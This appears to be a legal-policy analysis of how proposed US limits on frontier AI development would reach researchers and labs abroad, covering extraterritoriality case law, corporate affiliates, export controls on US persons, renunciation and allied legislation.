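Amodei wants legislation but calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI:

1. requirements to assess risks
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic had already promised to admit
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
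5. pacing the frontier of AI

The first three would add checks to a researcher's project without necessarily ending it. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh.

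A 90-day wait is a weak reason to emigrate. It is half as long as the shortest non-compete that TechSpot reported for Google DeepMind researchers in London. But the wait would recur with each new model, so a lab that finished two frontier models a year would spend 120 to 180 days of that year unable to use its newest one for AI research. Researchers who specialise in automating AI research might mind this much more than their colleagues would.

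### How courts read a statute that names no place

In their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar don't specify where it would apply, and they don't mention foreign affiliates or Americans abroad. When Sanders announced the bill, he spoke of banning dangerous systems "at home and around the world", but in the summary he and Casar propose to pursue the ban abroad through international agreements and export controls. A court would give more weight to the Act's wording than to a press statement.

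When a statute does not say whether it applies abroad, American judges presume that it applies only within the United States. This rule, called the presumption against extraterritoriality, assumes that legislators usually have domestic problems in mind, and it keeps judges from creating conflicts with foreign law that Congress may never have considered. The Supreme Court applied it to an American working abroad in *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991). Ali Boureslan, a US citizen whom an American oil company had transferred from Houston to Saudi Arabia, said that his employer had harassed and dismissed him because of his origins and religion. The Court held that the federal ban on job discrimination did not apply there, even though employer and employee were both American, because Congress had not clearly extended it. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), the Court added that general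 words such as "any" do not show an intention to regulate conduct abroad. The phrase "no person or entity" in the Sanders-Casar summary presumably would not show that intention either.

Cases are harder when relevant events happen on both sides of the border. *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) concerned Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia and lost money after it wrote down the value of a mortgage company it owned in Florida. They argued that the deception had taken place in Florida. The Court rejected the claim, holding that some activity in the United States was not enough because the statute dealt with fraud in the purchase and sale of securities, and these investors had bought theirs abroad.

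Under *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), courts first ask whether Congress clearly applied the statute to conduct abroad. If not, they identify the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the interests it protects, and ask whether the relevant events took place in the United States. *Abitron Austria v. Hetronic International* (2023) made the second step stricter. An Oklahoma maker of industrial remote controls had won about $96 million from foreign companies that used its trademarks, almost entirely on sales outside the United States. The Court set the award aside, and a majority of five held that the conduct relevant to the statute's focus must itself occur in the United States, even if the harm is felt there.

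If a dangerous model trained in London harmed people in Chicago, a prosecutor might argue that American law covers the training. After *Abitron*, that argument looks weak unless Congress has written the statute to cover foreign training that causes harm in the US.

Prosecutors could rely on one older case, *United States v. Bowman* (1922). Several men had planned to bill a shipping company owned by the US government for 1,000 tons of fuel oil in Rio de Janeiro while taking delivery of only 600. The fraud statute did not mention conduct abroad, but the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of the Americans among them. It reasoned that some criminal laws apply regardless of where the crime happens, because Congress passed them to protect the government itself from fraud or obstruction. Laws against ordinary crimes against individuals, such as murder and burglary, apply only within US territory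 unless Congress says otherwise, the Court said.

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A prosecutor could argue that a ban on such a system protects the government in the way *Bowman* requires. The argument is much weaker for the pause, which would apply to an advanced system whether or not it threatened anyone. In *United States v. Vilar* (2013), a federal appeals court limited *Bowman* to laws that protect the government's right to defend itself, but most people would describe AI safety rules as protecting the public.

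Congress could avoid the dispute with one sentence stating whom the law binds and in which country. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced, specifies both. Without such a sentence, a researcher in London would probably be safe from an American ban on AI training. But with 20 years in prison at stake, she and her employer's lawyers might want more certainty.

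### One London office under three drafts

Suppose a lab in San Francisco wants to move a 30-person training team to its London office, which will also house all the computers the team uses, and Britain has no limit of its own. How Congress drafts the law determines what the lab can do.

The first draft forbids anyone to develop an advanced AI system "in the United States", so the work is legal once the team and its computers are in London. This holds whether the office is a branch or a controlled affiliate. The team can keep its employer, its colleagues and most of its code, which a researcher who joins a startup has to leave behind. For a researcher willing to move abroad, a foreign office of her own firm is therefore the best exit.

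The lab would have to actually move the work, though. If five engineers stayed in San Francisco to keep the training software running, they would be developing the system in the United States, and a manager there who approved each run might be too.

The second draft adds that no company organised under American law may develop such a system anywhere, including through a foreign branch. The London team must then stop if its office is a branch, but can continue if the office is a subsidiary, because the law treats a subsidiary as a separate company. A lab with a branch would set up a British subsidiary and transfer the staff, contracts and computers to it. Registering a British company usually takes about a day, and the transfers might take some months.

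The American lab would have to keep some distance from its new affiliate. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant, the Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's actions merely because it owns and supervises the subsidiary, but is liable if it runs the plant itself. By analogy, the American lab could appoint the affiliate's directors and watch its budget. But if executives in San Francisco chose the training data and decided when to start each run, a court might find that the American company was developing the system. A law like the Sanders-Casar bill, which forbids funding some systems as well as developing them, would be stricter. Sending money from California is conduct in California, so the parent might break the law just by paying the affiliate's bills.

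Under the second draft, a large part of Google DeepMind could lawfully carry on, because it works in London through a British company, as long as it did the work itself. But an American lab with a small branch in London would have to close its project. Researchers at the branch could apply to Google DeepMind, unless some other rule bound them personally as Americans.

The third draft extends the ban to controlled affiliates, as the US embargo on Cuba does. The London team must then stop the banned work, whatever the legal form of its office, and so must Google DeepMind. Congress similarly extended the discrimination law within months of Boureslan losing his case, to protect US citizens who work abroad for American employers or for foreign companies that American employers control. Courts decide whether an American employer controls a foreign company by looking at how far the two share operations,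 managers, control of labour relations, and ownership or finance.

Enforcing a law against a foreign affiliate is relatively easy because the government can punish the US parent. Under US sanctions on Iran, for example, a US parent has faced civil penalties since 2012 if its foreign subsidiary does forbidden business with Iran. A San Francisco lab that could be dissolved over a training run in London would have a strong reason to cancel the run.

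If Congress copied all the Cuban rules, including those covering companies that individual Americans control, the ban would also bind a London lab founded by a US citizen, for as long as she controlled it. It might also cover a British startup majority-owned by American venture funds, which would close some labs in allied countries that look entirely foreign.

| Where the researcher would work | Draft one: in the United States | Draft two: also US companies and their branches | Draft three: also controlled affiliates |
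|---|---|---|---|
| US startup | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Foreign branch of a US lab | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Controlled affiliate of a US lab | Open | Open if it does the work itself | Closed |
| Allied lab without American owners | Open | Open | Open |
| Chinese or Gulf employer without American owners | Open | Open | Open |

Each draft binds companies abroad, if at all, through their legal ties to the United States, so a researcher's nationality doesn't change the table. The employers in the two bottom rows stay open to researchers under every draft. This assumes that those employers have enough chips outside the United States, and many may not.

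### Staff in one country and computers in another

AI researchers rarely work in the same place as the computers they use. A team in London can start a run in a Texas data centre, and a team in San Francisco can use computers in Norway. If Congress forbids development "in the United States" without defining that phrase, either arrangement could be lawful.

A court would have to decide what the statute focuses on. A threshold of 10^25 operations suggests that Congress cares about the computation, which would make the London team's run in Texas unlawful and might permit the San Francisco team's run in Norway. The verb "develop" suggests human work, which would reverse both outcomes. Neither reading makes much sense as policy, since a lab could avoid the law by moving only its computing abroad under the first, or only its researchers under the second.

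Patent courts have struggled with a similar question. In *NTP v. Research in Motion* (2005), the maker of the BlackBerry argued that its email system did not infringe American patents because a vital relay was in Canada. A federal appeals court held that customers used the system as a whole in the United States, where they controlled it and benefited from it. But the court also held that a patented method is used in the United States only if every step takes place there, so the company did not infringe the method claims. Training a model is more like a method than a device, so a lab could cite the case to argue that a training run computed in Norway did not take place wholly in the United States.

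Sanders and Casar would also punish attempts to "circumvent" the pause. A prosecutor might use that word against executives in San Francisco who rented Norwegian computers the day after the law took effect. The executives could reply that they had complied, because the law applies only to what is done in the United States. Judges tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so Congress would be unwise to rely on the word to cover work moved abroad.

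It could instead define development to include designing, directing or carrying out a training run while in the United States, as well as any run on computers there. Both teams would then have to stop. With this definition, even the first draft would cover labs whose only American connection is a cloud contract. A British company with British staff could not run a forbidden experiment on computers in Texas, and the American firm renting out the chips would have to find out what its customers were training. For a researcher thinking of joining a small lab in London or Toronto, that could matter more than the rules on affiliates, because American data centres may be the only ones the lab can afford.

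The speed limit that Amodei proposes would raise a further problem if it applied only to research in the United States. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in California and the law makes it wait 90 days before using the model for AI research. Staff in London could start using the model on the first day, and colleagues in California could read the results, so the company would hardly need to move anyone. The law could close this gap by attaching the waiting period to the model and binding its American owner wherever anyone used it, much as the second draft does. It could also cover affiliates that the owner controls, as the third draft does.

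### Whether the company itself could leave

Under the first draft, a firm could not escape the limit just by reincorporating abroad, though critics of a domestic limit often say firms would do this. A lab that became a British company but kept its researchers and computers in California would still be developing AI in the United States.

Changing the company's legal home matters more under the other two drafts. Suppose the American lab creates a British parent, and its shareholders swap their shares for shares in the parent. The parent then sets up a London subsidiary for the restricted work. The second draft doesn't cover that subsidiary, because the subsidiary is neither an American company nor a branch of one. The third may not cover it either if it applies only to subsidiaries owned by American companies, since the owner is now British. The lab has left the US on paper, but the same people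 own it and may still run it from San Francisco.

Tax law offers an answer to this manoeuvre. Since 2004, section 7874 of the Internal Revenue Code has treated a new foreign parent as an American company for tax purposes if the old company's shareholders still own at least 80% of it after the swap. The test depends on how much ownership has changed, regardless of the shareholders' nationality. That would be useful for a company such as Anthropic, whose shares now trade publicly and may belong to investors in dozens of countries. Congress could add a control test that counts a company as American if the people who direct its training decisions work in the United States.

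The tax rule makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new home. Under current regulations, the group must have at least 25% of its staff, payroll, assets and income there. A lab with 4,000 employees would need 1,000 of them in Britain, along with a quarter of its assets. That would be hard for a company whose most expensive equipment is in American data centres. An AI law could include the same exception, so that a lab that had truly moved would no longer count as American. Leaving it out would keep the lab under the law for longer.

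So the objection is strong mainly against a law that depends on where a company is registered. To escape a law that tests ownership and control, a lab would have to change its owners or move its management. It would also need a good share of its researchers to move, and some might refuse. A permanent ban would give a company much more reason to attempt this than a pause of a year or two.

Control tests also have a weakness, because the host country may object. In the 1960s, the US Treasury ordered Fruehauf, an American manufacturer, to stop its majority-owned French subsidiary from supplying trailers for delivery to China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court in Paris, and in 1965 an appeal court upheld the appointment of a temporary administrator, who ran the company and carried out the contract. Fruehauf had lost control of its subsidiary, and the Treasury dropped the matter.

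Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid people in the United Kingdom from complying with foreign measures that threaten British trade. Ministers used it in 1992 against American rules on subsidiaries' business with Cuba. If a British government wanted AI research in London to continue, it could use the Act to forbid compliance with the third draft. The affiliate would then break British law if it stopped its research, but continuing would expose its parent to American penalties. The parent's simplest way out might be to sell the London office to a buyer with no American ties. The 30 researchers could then resume their work there.

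## US rules that follow people and know-how abroad

Once a buyer with no American ties owns that London office, a statute that binds American companies no longer applies to it. But Congress could still bar any of the 30 researchers who are US citizens from continuing the work. It has restricted weapons work this way for decades. The existing rules differ in whom they bind, what they forbid and how readily officials grant permission. Anyone drafting a nationality rule for AI would probably start from one of them.

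### Who counts as a US person

Several of these rules bind "US persons". For the rules on weapons work, the Bureau of Industry and Security applies the term to US citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees wherever they are, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and any person in the United States.

Because the definition of a US person includes anyone in the United States, a visa holder's status depends on where she is. An engineer on a work visa is a US person in San Francisco and stops being one when she leaves the country. If she joins a team in Beijing and later flies back for a conference, she is a US person again while she answers that team's questions from the United States. The Justice Department's rule on sales of sensitive data uses the same phrase, and CustomsMobile's *United States person or U.S. person* includes the official example of a citizen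 of a hostile country who counts as a US person because she is in the United States.

She is also a "foreign person" under the deemed-export rules, which use that term for everyone except US citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees. Those rules can therefore forbid her employer to show her certain code, even though another rule can forbid her to help a Beijing lab as if she were American.

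Congress and the agencies don't always define "U.S. person" this way. The arms-export definition in CustomsMobile's *U.S. person* leaves out people who are merely in the country. The definition in a 2008 intellectual property statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 8101*, leaves out individuals who live abroad and work for a foreign employer. Copying that definition into an AI law would exempt an American who lives in Britain and works for a British lab, even though a nationality rule is meant to cover such people.

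### A ban on helping

Section 744.6 of the export regulations forbids US persons to "support" work on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons without a licence. According to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons*, the Commerce Department spelled out what "support" means in March 2021 and extended the rule to military intelligence in China, Russia and some other countries.

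Under the Code of Federal Regulations, support includes any contract, service or employment that a person knows may assist one of these uses. This applies even if the person exports nothing and uses no American technology. Officials must refuse a licence if the person's help would contribute materially to a weapons programme, and they presume refusal if it would support military intelligence. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

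An AI version could forbid US persons to take any job they know may assist a training run above a set size. It would apply to a US citizen at a British lab whether she designed the run, recruited its designers or kept the accounts. A drafter would probably exempt accountants, but the clause otherwise needs little change.

The Commerce Department could not simply add all AI training to the section, though. Its authority comes from section 1753 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration* explains that section 1753 directs the President to control what US persons do anywhere in the world in relation to particular weapons. A slowdown that covered harmless commercial models would need new legislation.

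### The chip plants in October 2022

The Bureau did use section 744.6 against China's chip industry. It reasoned that weapons designers use supercomputers built from advanced chips, so Americans who helped certain Chinese plants make such chips might be supporting weapons of mass destruction. It published the rule on 7 October 2022, and the part on US persons took effect five days later.

American suppliers reacted at once. Lam Research and KLA, which make chip-manufacturing equipment, stopped installing and servicing tools at Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of memory chips, and withdrew the staff stationed there. ASML, a Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, told its American employees and its foreign employees living in the United States to stop serving any customers in China while it worked out what the rule meant.

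Chinese companies had a harder problem, because some of their leaders were American. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 US citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Naura, an equipment maker, told its American engineers to stop development work. YMTC asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave, according to the Financial Times. A widely shared Twitter thread exaggerated when it claimed that every American in the industry had resigned overnight. Gerald Yin, a US citizen who founded the equipment maker AMEC, stayed on as chairman, and the company's annual report in 2025 listed him as a Chinese national.

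The companies had gone further than the rule required. The rule covered shipping, transferring and servicing equipment and materials for particular plants, and the Bureau soon explained that it applied to people who authorise a shipment, deliver it or service the machines. In October 2023 the Bureau added that explanation to the regulations, along with an exclusion for clerical work and an exemption for individuals who work for companies based in the United States or listed partner countries. ASML's American employees could then serve Chinese plants on the company's behalf. The exemption depends on the employer, so an American freelancer may service a machine for a Dutch client but needs a licence to do the same work for a Chinese one.

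The episode is good evidence that a rule on individuals can remove people from sensitive jobs within days, at least when their employers enforce it. Lam and KLA had American licences and reputations to protect, while Naura and YMTC still depended on foreign parts. An AI lab in Beijing that buys nothing from the United States would have less reason to send its American staff home.

An exact copy of the chip rule would also fit AI poorly, because it would not bind a researcher who invents a training algorithm in Beijing without shipping or servicing anything. The weapons rule's wording on employment would bind her.

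### Two nuclear models

The statute on atomic weapons is far stricter. Section 2122 (govinfo, *The Public Health and Welfare*) forbids any person "inside or outside of the United States" to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon. In 2004, Congress added the wording that covers location and participation in development. American courts have jurisdiction if a US national commits the offence abroad. The only exception is for the government's own weapons programme, so a private researcher has no licence to apply for. According to govinfo, the penalty is 25 years to life in prison and a fine of up to $2 million.

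US nationals are citizens and a small number of others, mainly people born in American Samoa. Permanent residents are not nationals, so to charge one living abroad, a prosecutor would need some other connection to the United States, such as an effect on its commerce. Courts also have jurisdiction over anyone who aids or conspires with a person they can already try. If Congress copied this provision for AI, a French citizen in London could face American charges because she worked on a project with an American. Her employer might then take Americans off the project, or stop hiring them, to protect everyone else.

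Civil nuclear work comes under a milder rule, Part 810 of the energy regulations. It applies to "all persons subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" who help produce special nuclear material abroad, according to the text on CustomsMobile. Special nuclear material means plutonium and certain kinds of uranium. Because reactors produce plutonium, the rule also covers ordinary power stations. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference* notes that the rule applies to knowledge and expertise as well as documents.

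Permission under Part 810 depends on the country and the technology. The Energy Department has given everyone advance permission for most civil nuclear work in listed countries. eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810* lists allies such as Canada, France and Japan, but also Kazakhstan and Morocco. Work in an unlisted country needs the Secretary of Energy's specific approval. So does help with enrichment, reprocessing and a few other sensitive technologies, even in listed countries.

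Prosecutors have used the law behind this rule against Allen Ho, an engineer and naturalised US citizen. Without authorisation, he recruited American nuclear experts to help a Chinese state power company design and make reactor parts. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and received two years in prison and a $20,000 fine. The maximum prison sentence was ten years, or life for someone who intended to give a foreign country an advantage. The Energy Department can also impose civil penalties, which in 2022 could reach $112,131.

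Part 810 may be the most useful model for rules on Americans working at an allied lab. Congress could let them do most AI research in Britain without seeking approval, but require individual approval for one or two kinds, such as using a frontier model to design its successor. That line would be hard to draw because a researcher can move from ordinary software engineering to automated AI research in an afternoon, whereas uranium enrichment is a distinct industrial process.

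### Defence services and a Gulf employer

The arms regulations restrict assistance as well as equipment. A defence service includes helping a foreigner design, make or use an item on the US munitions list. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, providing such a service counts as an export whether it happens in the United States or abroad. Americans need the State Department's approval first, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

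One case closely resembles a researcher's move to a Gulf employer. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, who had worked for American intelligence agencies or the military, became managers at a company in the United Arab Emirates that ran hacking operations for the Emirati government between 2016 and 2019. Some of the company's staff had previously done similar work for an American contractor that had the necessary approvals. The three men were warned that they needed a licence but continued without one. In September 2021 they agreed to pay about $1.7 million in total and accept limits on their future work, and the Justice Department deferred prosecution.

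The settlement shows that the United States will pursue people for what they do in a friendly country. But it came nearly two years after the work ended, and none of the men went to prison. A Gulf employer offering several million dollars a year could cover a penalty of that size in advance.

Congress responded to this kind of recruitment in 2022 by barring many former intelligence employees from working for foreign governments for 30 months after they leave. The ban depends on the job a person used to have. A similar law for people who had worked on frontier models could, on paper, still apply to a visa holder after she left the country, unlike a rule on US persons. She might have to sign an undertaking before her lab gave her access to the models, so that she knew about the limit while American courts could still reach her.

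### Controls on know-how

A rule on US persons restricts the work someone does for an employer, while export controls on technology restrict the sharing of controlled American information, whoever holds it. If a researcher in a San Francisco lab shares such information with a foreign colleague, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese-born colleague who has become Canadian therefore counts as Canadian. The arms rules are stricter. They treat the same release as an export to every country whose citizenship she has ever held, so she would count as Chinese too.

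The regulations exempt fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish. The exemption ends as soon as the researcher or her company decides to keep the results proprietary, so it does not cover a frontier lab's unpublished training methods, although a university paper on the same subject would usually qualify.

Even academics can lose the exemption. John Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor, gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to controlled data while working on an Air Force drone contract. A jury convicted him under the arms rules in 2008, and he received a four-year sentence.

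Without the exemption, a lab needs a licence only if the information is on the control list for the country concerned. The list has no general entry for ways of training large AI models, so a Californian lab can show a Chinese colleague most of its training research without asking the government, though some information about advanced chips would need a licence.

If the Bureau added training methods to the list, a researcher could undo the control by publishing them, since information that anyone can freely obtain is not subject to the regulations. She might be breaking her contract or revealing a trade secret, but her next employer could still read the paper. The Bureau already controls a few items even after someone posts them online, including files that let a machine produce a gun and some encryption software. It could make a similar exception for AI methods, but that would invite a challenge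 on free-speech grounds.

Experience is harder to control than files. Until 2016, the definition of a release included applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" (govinfo, 2014). A researcher who used her American experience to fix a failing training run in London might have met that definition if the subject had been on the control list. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) rewrote its definitions, a release has required an inspection or a spoken or written exchange. She may now use controlled knowledge without sharing it, but she needs permission to explain it to foreign colleagues, so the change helps little in a research team.

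#### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the first control on model weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run a copy of the model. The control covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, except weights the developer had released openly.

The control would have covered model weights trained abroad on advanced American chips. If a British team had trained a model in London on those chips, its weights would have been subject to US export rules wherever they went next, and so would any version that someone else had trained further. Even with no American members, the team would have needed US permission to send the weights to some countries.

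The rule was never applied in practice. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. An analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirms that the entry for model weights is gone.

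Remote use is mostly free of export control as well. The Bureau has long held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American servers without downloading it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The November rule narrows that freedom by requiring licences for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It restricts chip exporters and data centres but does not stop an American from working as a researcher for one of those Chinese companies.

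### What the United States could do to an AI researcher today

No US rule now forbids a US citizen to do ordinary AI research for a Chinese company. But a citizen who knows that the work may help Chinese military intelligence needs a licence, which officials will probably refuse. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have also barred US persons from investing in Chinese companies that train models above certain sizes, though working for one of these companies for a salary is generally still legal.

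The Bureau could go further without Congress. Section 744.6 lets it notify a named individual that a particular activity needs a licence because it might support weapons work. An official may give this notice orally if written notice follows within two working days. The Bureau justified its November rule partly by arguing that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction. It made a similar argument about chips in 2022. This reasoning might support a rule against working for leading Chinese labs, but it would be very hard to apply to a British lab.

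Officials have been slow to use their powers, though. In August 2026 six members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to stop Americans from working for Chinese and Russian civilian intelligence agencies. Congress had authorised such limits in 2022, but the government never fully imposed them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek China intelligence work ban* (2026). The lawmakers complained that foreign spy agencies could still legally hire consultants in the United States. The government may not hurry to restrict commercial AI jobs if it has not closed that gap in four years.

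Senator Hawley's bill on decoupling from China would bar US persons from doing AI research in China or with certain Chinese institutions. Like the Sanders-Casar bill, it will lapse on 3 January. Even if it were enacted, US citizens could still work in London or Abu Dhabi, because the bill is meant to hold back China rather than slow AI development everywhere.

### Which exits each model would close

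A nationality rule for an AI slowdown could forbid restricted work everywhere, as the atomic weapons statute does; permit it in listed countries, as Part 810 does; or forbid it only in listed countries, as the chip rule does. Assuming the AI version covers employment, each approach would affect a US citizen who has left a San Francisco lab as follows.

| New employer | Copy of the atomic weapons statute | Copy of Part 810 | Copy of the chip rule's geography |
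|---|---|---|---|
| British lab | Closed | Open, except for techniques listed as sensitive | Open |
| Gulf employer | Closed | Open only if its country is listed or officials approve the job | Open |
| Chinese employer | Closed | Closed unless officials approve the job | Closed for work in China |

Whether the law lists permitted or forbidden countries makes the most difference for the Gulf. With a list of forbidden countries, a US citizen could go to Abu Dhabi until the US government decided not to trust it, rather than having to wait for the government to approve it. That decision would probably depend more on diplomacy and chip sales than on anything about researchers.

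The bottom right cell contains a loophole. The chip rule applies to plants in China, which a company can't easily move. An AI lab needs only offices and a connection to computers, so a Chinese company could avoid a similar rule by employing Americans in Singapore. The Bureau's November rule on computing power avoids this problem because it depends on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters, and an AI law could apply the same test to employers.

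A law that used the export-control definition of a US person would treat a permanent resident like a citizen. An exact copy of the atomic weapons statute might not cover her, as long as no American worked with her and her work did not affect American commerce.

Once a visa holder has left the United States, she may work for any foreign employer in the table, unless a law still binds former lab staff abroad. While she is still in San Francisco, she may not start working remotely for a forbidden employer, and if the rule bans any kind of support, she would be wise not to advise one informally either. The rule gives her a reason to leave sooner and to stay away. It also leaves some of the people most likely to want a job in China free to take one, since a Chinese citizen on a work visa can go home and work there, while her American colleague may not. A French citizen who has always worked in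 London may take any of these jobs, as long as she does no work for a forbidden employer while visiting the United States.

### Giving up a passport or a green card

A US citizen can renounce her citizenship before an American consular officer abroad, but she will be stateless if she has no other nationality. Renouncing is therefore easiest for dual nationals. It is harder for naturalised Americans from China, which does not recognise dual nationality, because they would have to apply to regain Chinese nationality.

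Under section 877A of the tax code, people who renounce US citizenship with a net worth of at least $2 million are generally taxed as if they had sold everything they own the day before. A researcher with $20 million of untaxed gains on her shares would owe roughly $4.5 million, at a rate of 23.8% after an exemption of about $900,000. If the shares are in a private company, she may have to pay the tax before she can sell them. The same tax applies to people who give up a green card after holding it in at least eight of the past 15 years. A more recent permanent resident can file a form and leave without paying it.

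A new employer might pay the tax, so it would deter people with modest offers more than the most sought-after researchers. Losing the right to live in the United States may matter more than the tax. A former citizen needs permission to enter the country, even to visit her parents, and consular officers may ask why she left.

Renouncing citizenship also doesn't excuse earlier conduct. Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot, became an Australian citizen and renounced his US citizenship. American prosecutors accuse him of training Chinese military pilots in South Africa between 2010 and 2012, when they contend he was still a US citizen. Australia arrested him in 2022 and approved his extradition in December 2024. He denies the charges and challenged the extradition decision in court. An AI researcher would therefore have to finish renouncing her citizenship before starting the forbidden job.

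### Speech and travel

Sharing research is a form of speech, so the First Amendment limits how far these controls can go. In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing system, by then run by the Commerce Department, was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The court objected that the system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and did not provide for prompt review by a court. The ruling did not become a lasting precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

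These decisions would help a researcher who wanted to post a new training method online more than one who wanted to explain it privately to a forbidden employer. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even when Americans wanted to teach those groups peaceful ways of settling disputes. The justices distinguished help given in coordination with a group from independent speech, which remained lawful. By analogy, Congress could probably forbid Americans to advise a Chinese military lab. A ban on advising British companies would be harder to defend on the same reasoning, because the Court relied heavily on the danger the terrorist groups posed.

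The government might also try to keep a citizen from leaving. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the State Department could not refuse the artist Rockwell Kent a passport over his alleged Communist sympathies. The Court said the Fifth Amendment protects the liberty to travel, but it ruled on the narrower ground that Congress had not authorised the refusal. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), it let the department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents from abroad. Together the cases suggest that the government may restrict travel based on a person's likely conduct, particularly if national security is at stake, but not on her beliefs alone.

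Agee did not come home after the US revoked his passport. He travelled on papers from Grenada and later Nicaragua. Revoking a passport would work better against a researcher who is still in San Francisco, but only if she is an American with no second passport.

Immigration rules let officials stop a foreigner from leaving in some cases, including when they believe the person will disclose defence secrets. In the 1950s, US officials kept the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in the country for five years before letting him return to China, where he led the missile programme. Today, officials would struggle to justify detaining hundreds of engineers over commercial research.

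### Someone who does not come back

Prosecutors have the most success with people who eventually return to the United States. Virgil Griffith, an American who worked on the cryptocurrency Ethereum and lived in Singapore, spoke at a conference in Pyongyang in 2019 after the State Department had refused him permission to go. He maintained that his talk covered only public information. Agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport that November. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the sanctions on North Korea, and a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison.

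In 1992 the chess champion Bobby Fischer played a match in Yugoslavia despite a written warning that American sanctions forbade it, and won about $3.35 million. A grand jury indicted him, but he stayed out of the United States and lived freely abroad for nearly 12 years, until Japan detained him in 2004 for travelling on a revoked passport. Iceland gave him citizenship the next year, and he never stood trial.

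A frontier researcher in Britain would find it harder than Fischer did to ignore a US ban, because Britain extradites people to the United States. But the extradition treaty may not help US prosecutors if AI research is lawful in Britain. In China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, she would be safe from arrest for as long as she stayed. Prosecutors would have little trouble finding out about her job, since her employer would probably announce her hiring and her name might appear on its papers. She could expect to lose access to her American bank accounts and unsold shares, and she would risk arrest if she changed planes in a country that extradites people to the United States.

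## An allied or global restriction

Britain might refuse to extradite an American researcher for AI work that is legal in Britain. If Parliament adopted the American limit, it would remove that obstacle to extradition and eliminate most of the jobs that had tempted her to move. Her nationality would also matter less, because British law would apply to everyone working in Britain. An allied restriction can therefore keep researchers from moving their work abroad in cases where the United States can only partly do so by itself, but each allied government has to pass its own law.

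### From an agreement to a criminal charge

A treaty binds the governments that join it, but prosecutors usually cannot charge a researcher until a national legislature makes her conduct a crime. British courts do not apply a treaty to private people until Parliament legislates. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty is not enforceable American law unless Congress passes a law to implement it or the treaty itself is meant to take effect without such a law.

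After ratifying a treaty, a country can take more than a year to write it into domestic law. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the act that applied it to companies and individuals until October 1998. For those eighteen months, the convention imposed duties on the US government but not on private chemists.

Governments can also pass similar laws without a treaty. This avoids the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, but the laws may set different limits. If Congress set its limit at 10^25 operations and Britain chose 10^26, a researcher could still move to London to do training runs between those limits. At $2 an hour for each chip, those runs would cost roughly $14 million to $140 million, a range that includes a lot of serious research.

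A restriction is easier to enforce when allied countries pass matching laws. If the United States and Britain both made a violation punishable by at least a year in prison, it would qualify for extradition under their treaty. British ministers would also have little reason to shield an American lab's London affiliate from US rules.

### What each new member closes

Britain is probably the largest allied destination for a researcher leaving San Francisco. A British limit would cover Google DeepMind's headquarters, Ineffable Intelligence and the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Extending the limit to France would cover Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own large models. Including Canada would cover Cohere in Toronto, and including Japan would cover Sakana AI, which former Google researchers founded in Tokyo. Japan also makes equipment and materials that chip factories need. The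 Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would matter mainly as suppliers, because their companies make the chipmaking machines, memory and processors that every frontier lab depends on.

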